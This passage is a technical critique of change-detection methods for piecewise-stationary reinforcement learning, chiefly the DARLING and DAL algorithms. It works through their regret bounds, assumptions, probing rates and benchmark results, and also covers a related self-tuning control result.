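A probing episode can lose up to H units of reward. With N changes, the probes therefore lose at most about H · √(NSAH/T) · T = √(SAH³NT) units in total, ignoring logarithms. This is the same order as the reward lost while learning each new model, which explains the factor √(SAH).

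Like other tests of the model, DARLING reacts to changes that don't affect the optimal policy. It assumes nothing about how a change in one record relates to the others.

### The version for linear MDPs

When there are too many states to visit, Gerogiannis and colleagues assume a linear MDP. In this model, each state-action pair has a known list of d features, and rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of those features. The agent then needs to monitor only d state-action pairs at each step, as long as their feature lists are linearly independent.

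After each restart, the agent acts at random for a calibration period to find pairs that random actions reach often. In one benchmark, with seven actions, ten features, ten steps and 50,000 episodes, the formula for the length of this period gives about 56,000 episodes, more than the whole run. In the experiments, Gerogiannis and colleagues instead chose the pairs from the known features.

The agent cannot keep a record for every possible next state, so it monitors the features of the next state. A change in their average always means that the transitions have changed, but the transitions can change without affecting the average unless an extra condition holds. For example, if the next state used to be an average one and is now equally likely to be either of two extremes, the average features may stay the same. The value of acting optimally can still rise, because the agent can choose a different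 action in each extreme state.

### The lower bound and the matching upper bound

Gerogiannis and colleagues proved that for any algorithm, there is a piecewise-stationary MDP on which its dynamic regret is at least of order √(SAH³NT). For linear MDPs, the lower bound is of order d√(H³NT). They describe these as the first lower bounds for this setting.

The proof for finite MDPs divides the run into N + 1 equal segments. In each segment, one combination of state, action and step is slightly more likely than the others to lead to a rewarding state, and the agent has to find it among about SAH candidates. This search adds regret of about √(SAH³T/N) in a segment of T/N episodes, or about √(SAH³NT) over N such segments.

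The bound would also apply to an agent that knew all the change points, so it measures the regret from relearning after a change, not from detecting it. Huang and colleagues make this point about their own bounds for bandits. They believe that reacting to unknown change points is the real bottleneck, so bounds of this kind may be too low.

Gerogiannis and colleagues show that DARLING's regret has the same order, up to logarithmic factors, if its base learner is optimal for stationary MDPs. One such learner is UCB-MQ, a variant of Q-learning. The proof adds up the reward lost to detection delays, probing and learning. It requires that random actions reach every state at every step with probability at least p_m, that the change points are far enough apart, and that the changes have a fixed minimum size, since smaller changes take more observations to detect.

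The processes used to prove the lower bound do not meet these conditions. Their changes become smaller as the segments become longer, so a few probes could not detect them, and random actions cannot reach every state at every step. The two bounds therefore apply to different sets of processes. Adding an easily detected change at each change point of the construction might make both bounds apply to the same processes.

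### What the conditions require in numbers

If the first condition is taken literally, no MDP with more than one state satisfies it, because each episode starts in a given state and every other state has probability zero at step 1. In all five finite benchmarks, most states also have probability zero at step 2, because a single step can lead to only a few of them. A sensible fix would be to count only the combinations of state and step that random actions can reach.

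Even under ideal conditions, p_m cannot exceed 1/S, because the probabilities of the S states add up to 1. A probing episode therefore yields an observation of a given state, action and step with a guaranteed probability q = p_m/A of at most 1/(SA). The appendix uses q to calculate how many probing episodes must come before the first change:

n/q + log T/(4q²) + √( n log T/(2q³) + log²T/(16q⁴) )

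Here n is the number of observations the detector needs from before the change. Even with n = 0, the formula gives log T/(2q²).

For ten states, two actions, five steps per episode and 50,000 episodes, the best possible q is 0.05, and the formula requires at least 2,164 probing episodes. The published rate (with natural logarithms) gives one probing episode in 5,236, so the first change must come after at least 11 million episodes. A run of 50,000 episodes is too short for this, so at that length the theorem covers only processes that never change. T must reach about 650 billion before the required first segment fits into the run.

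Some of this comes from a loose step in the proof, which uses Hoeffding's inequality and so bounds rare events as if they varied as much as coin tosses. A sharper inequality would not change the conclusion, because the agent needs 211 probing episodes, spread over 1.1 million episodes, to get even one observation with probability at least 1 − 1/T.

The loose step also weakens the claim that the upper and lower bounds match. Gerogiannis and colleagues treat p_m as a constant. Since p_m is at most 1/S, their bound on the regret from detection delays exceeds √(SAH³NT) by a factor of at least SA/H, ignoring logarithms. SA/H is 4 in the example and 16 in a benchmark with 40 states, four actions and ten steps. The bounds therefore depend in the same way on the number of changes and episodes, but not on the size of the MDP. A sharper inequality would remove the excess if p_m is close to 1/S, but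 in many problems p_m is far smaller because random actions rarely reach some states.

### The experiments

Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DARLING on five finite and five linear benchmarks, with 50,000 episodes per run. They drew segment lengths at random, for an average of about 9, 76 or 659 changes, and also tested gradual drift. They compared DARLING with MASTER in all the benchmarks. The finite benchmarks also included RestartQ-UCB and a version of it that needs no advance knowledge of the changes, and the linear benchmarks included three methods that discount old data or restart on a schedule.

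DARLING earned the most reward in every benchmark with abrupt changes and also did well under drift, where it beat RestartQ-UCB in the finite benchmarks. It took 0.83 milliseconds per episode in the finite benchmarks and 1.67 in the linear ones, faster than MASTER. Gerogiannis and colleagues note that the experiments violate the theorem's assumptions in almost all cases, and take the results as evidence that the method works even when those assumptions don't hold.

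However, the published settings give DARLING very little data for detection. The table shows how often it probes before its first restart.

| Benchmark | States | Actions | Steps | Episodes between probes | Probing episodes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | 10 | 2 | 5 | 5,236 | 10 |
| DeepSea | 11 | 2 | 5 | 4,992 | 11 |
| FourRoom | 40 | 4 | 10 | 1,309 | 39 |
| NRoom | 84 | 4 | 18 | 674 | 75 |
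| Forked RiverSwim | 11 | 3 | 12 | 2,631 | 20 |

Each run in the linear benchmarks has only four probing episodes. In the runs with 659 changes, the combination lock changes every 76 episodes on average, or about 69 times between two probes.

A record gains at most one observation per probing episode. For n outcomes between 0 and 1, the GLR statistic is at most n log 2, which it reaches when the first half of the outcomes are all 0 and the second half all 1. The threshold in the experiments was log(n^{3/2}√T). With T = 50,000, a record needs at least 14 observations to reach it. DARLING therefore cannot raise an alarm in the combination lock, in DeepSea or in any of the linear benchmarks.

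In the other three benchmarks, the changes affect rewards at distant goals. Detecting such a change would require at least 14 probing episodes in which the agent reached the same goal at the same step and took the same action, which is almost impossible with random actions.

The same researchers found this defect in MASTER, whose thresholds are too high. DARLING has it because it has too few observations. So either the experiments used settings other than the published ones, or DARLING's advantage came from something other than detecting changes.

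### What may explain the gains

If DARLING never restarts, it is almost the same as its base learner running alone, and that learner may be better than those in the baselines. The base learners, UCB-MQ and its linear counterpart LSVI-UCB++, have optimal guarantees for stationary problems. The paper names no baseline that runs either of them without restarts, although that comparison would show how much the detectors contribute.

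Never restarting is also a reasonable strategy in several of these benchmarks. In the combination lock, the agent must choose the right action at every step to reach the end of one of two paths. The reward is 1 at one end and 0.25 at the other, and these rewards swap at each change. A learner that ignores the swaps and always goes to the same end receives 0.625 per visit on average, while one that restarts often has to relearn the path each time. In Forked RiverSwim, the rewards at the two ends are 1 and 0.95, so a learner that ignores the changes loses at most 5% of the reward at the end.

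Gerogiannis and colleagues also found that the choice of which state-action pairs to monitor had very little effect on reward in the linear benchmarks. They present this as a sign of robustness, but we would also expect it if the detectors never raised an alarm.

The probing rate is so low mainly because of the factor log²T, which is 117 for 50,000 episodes. Without it, DARLING would probe the combination lock once every 45 episodes, and the regret bound would have the same order apart from logarithmic factors. Detection would still be slow, because random actions reach the end of a given path in about 6% of episodes, so each action there would be observed only about 33 times in the whole run. If the ends swapped halfway through, the alarm on a given record would come about 17,000 episodes later.

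The base learner's own data would reveal the swap much sooner. If the learner had collected the reward of 1 at the end of a path 500 times before that reward fell to 0.25, the same GLR detector, with the same threshold, would raise an alarm after four more visits. In all five finite benchmarks, each abrupt change affects something that the previously optimal policy uses, so a learner following that policy would see the change without probing. These benchmarks therefore do not test the case that requires forced exploration, in which only a neglected action improves.

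The DAL experiments support using the learner's own data. In the problems with finitely many actions, Gerogiannis and colleagues also ran the detector on the observations that the bandit algorithm collected, and report that this often detected changes before a forced cycle was complete. Using these observations doesn't make false alarms more likely in principle, because between changes an action's rewards have the same distribution whether the algorithm or the schedule chose it.

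Forced exploration can have contributed little to most of DAL's results, because with 50,000 rounds and the published rate, the first cycle is longer than the run in every problem without contexts (side information that the agent receives before it acts). The agent therefore takes each forced action only once before the first alarm, and nearly all the evidence for that alarm must come from the bandit algorithm's own choices. The DARLING paper does not mention using the base learner's data as evidence for an alarm.

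### A control problem in which changes reveal themselves

In some problems, the agent does not need to probe at all. Madhusudanarao and Singh (2026), in *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation*, study a controller that tries to keep a machine's output close to zero despite random disturbances. In the simplest case, the output y responds to the input u as

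y_{t+1} = a·y_t + b·u_t + w_{t+1}

where w is the disturbance. The best input is u_t = −(a/b)·y_t, which cancels everything predictable and leaves only the disturbance in the output.

Suppose a rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while b stays at 1. The old controller still subtracts 0.5·y_t, so the output becomes 0.3·y_t + w_{t+1}, and its variance rises by about 10%. The controller can detect this increase by comparing the average squared output with the known variance of the disturbance.

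Some changes can't be detected from the output. If a and b both double, the ratio a/b stays the same and the output still contains only the disturbance. The old controller is still the best one, so missing the change does no harm. In a bandit, however, a change that the agent can't see may mean that its current choice is no longer the best.

Madhusudanarao and Singh's algorithm first explores at random, then controls the machine and monitors its output. It explores again only after an alarm. For a machine that might become unstable under the old controller, it also raises an alarm when the controller computes an input well outside the permitted range.

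With C changes, they prove that the regret is of order (C + 1) log T with high probability. Regret here is the sum of the squared predictable parts of the output that the controller failed to cancel. For bandits that can change without the learner observing it, Garivier and Moulines had shown that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √T, even with only two change points. The results differ because the controller gets evidence of a change while controlling the system.

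The result requires more prior knowledge than DARLING. The controller must know the variance of the disturbance and the smallest rise in output variance that a change can cause, and the changes must again be far enough apart. The constants in the result are also large. For disturbances uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, a 10% rise in variance, 50,000 steps and a failure probability of 5%, the formula requires an average over more than 12 million recorded outputs. This guarantee, like DARLING's, therefore applies only to much longer runs.

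### Restarting or adapting continually

All of these methods restart after an alarm, whereas discounting and sliding windows adapt continually. Gerogiannis and colleagues compared the two approaches under drift, which might seem poorly suited to restarts. They changed the parameters of three kinds of bandit problem by a small random step in every round. The rival method, WeightUCB, gradually discounts old data, and they gave it the true amount of variation in each run.

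When the drift was slowest, WeightUCB had 7.3 times DAL's regret in one kind of problem and 3.4 times in another. Gerogiannis and colleagues explain that slow drift is hard to tell from noise over a short period, so an algorithm for stationary problems works well until the accumulated change is large enough to trigger a restart. With faster drift, WeightUCB had lower regret than DAL in two of the three kinds of problem, because DAL's estimates went out of date before its detector had enough evidence for a restart.

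Gerogiannis and colleagues also cite *The Complexity of Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, by Peng and Papadimitriou (2024), for the suggestion that restarting can have better worst-case computational complexity guarantees than continual adaptation. In the machine example from the first section, a change in the success rate of one repair altered every entry of the optimal Q-function, so an agent that keeps the whole function up to date may have to recompute all of it after every small change. Restarting may reduce computation, but the agent still has to collect its data again.
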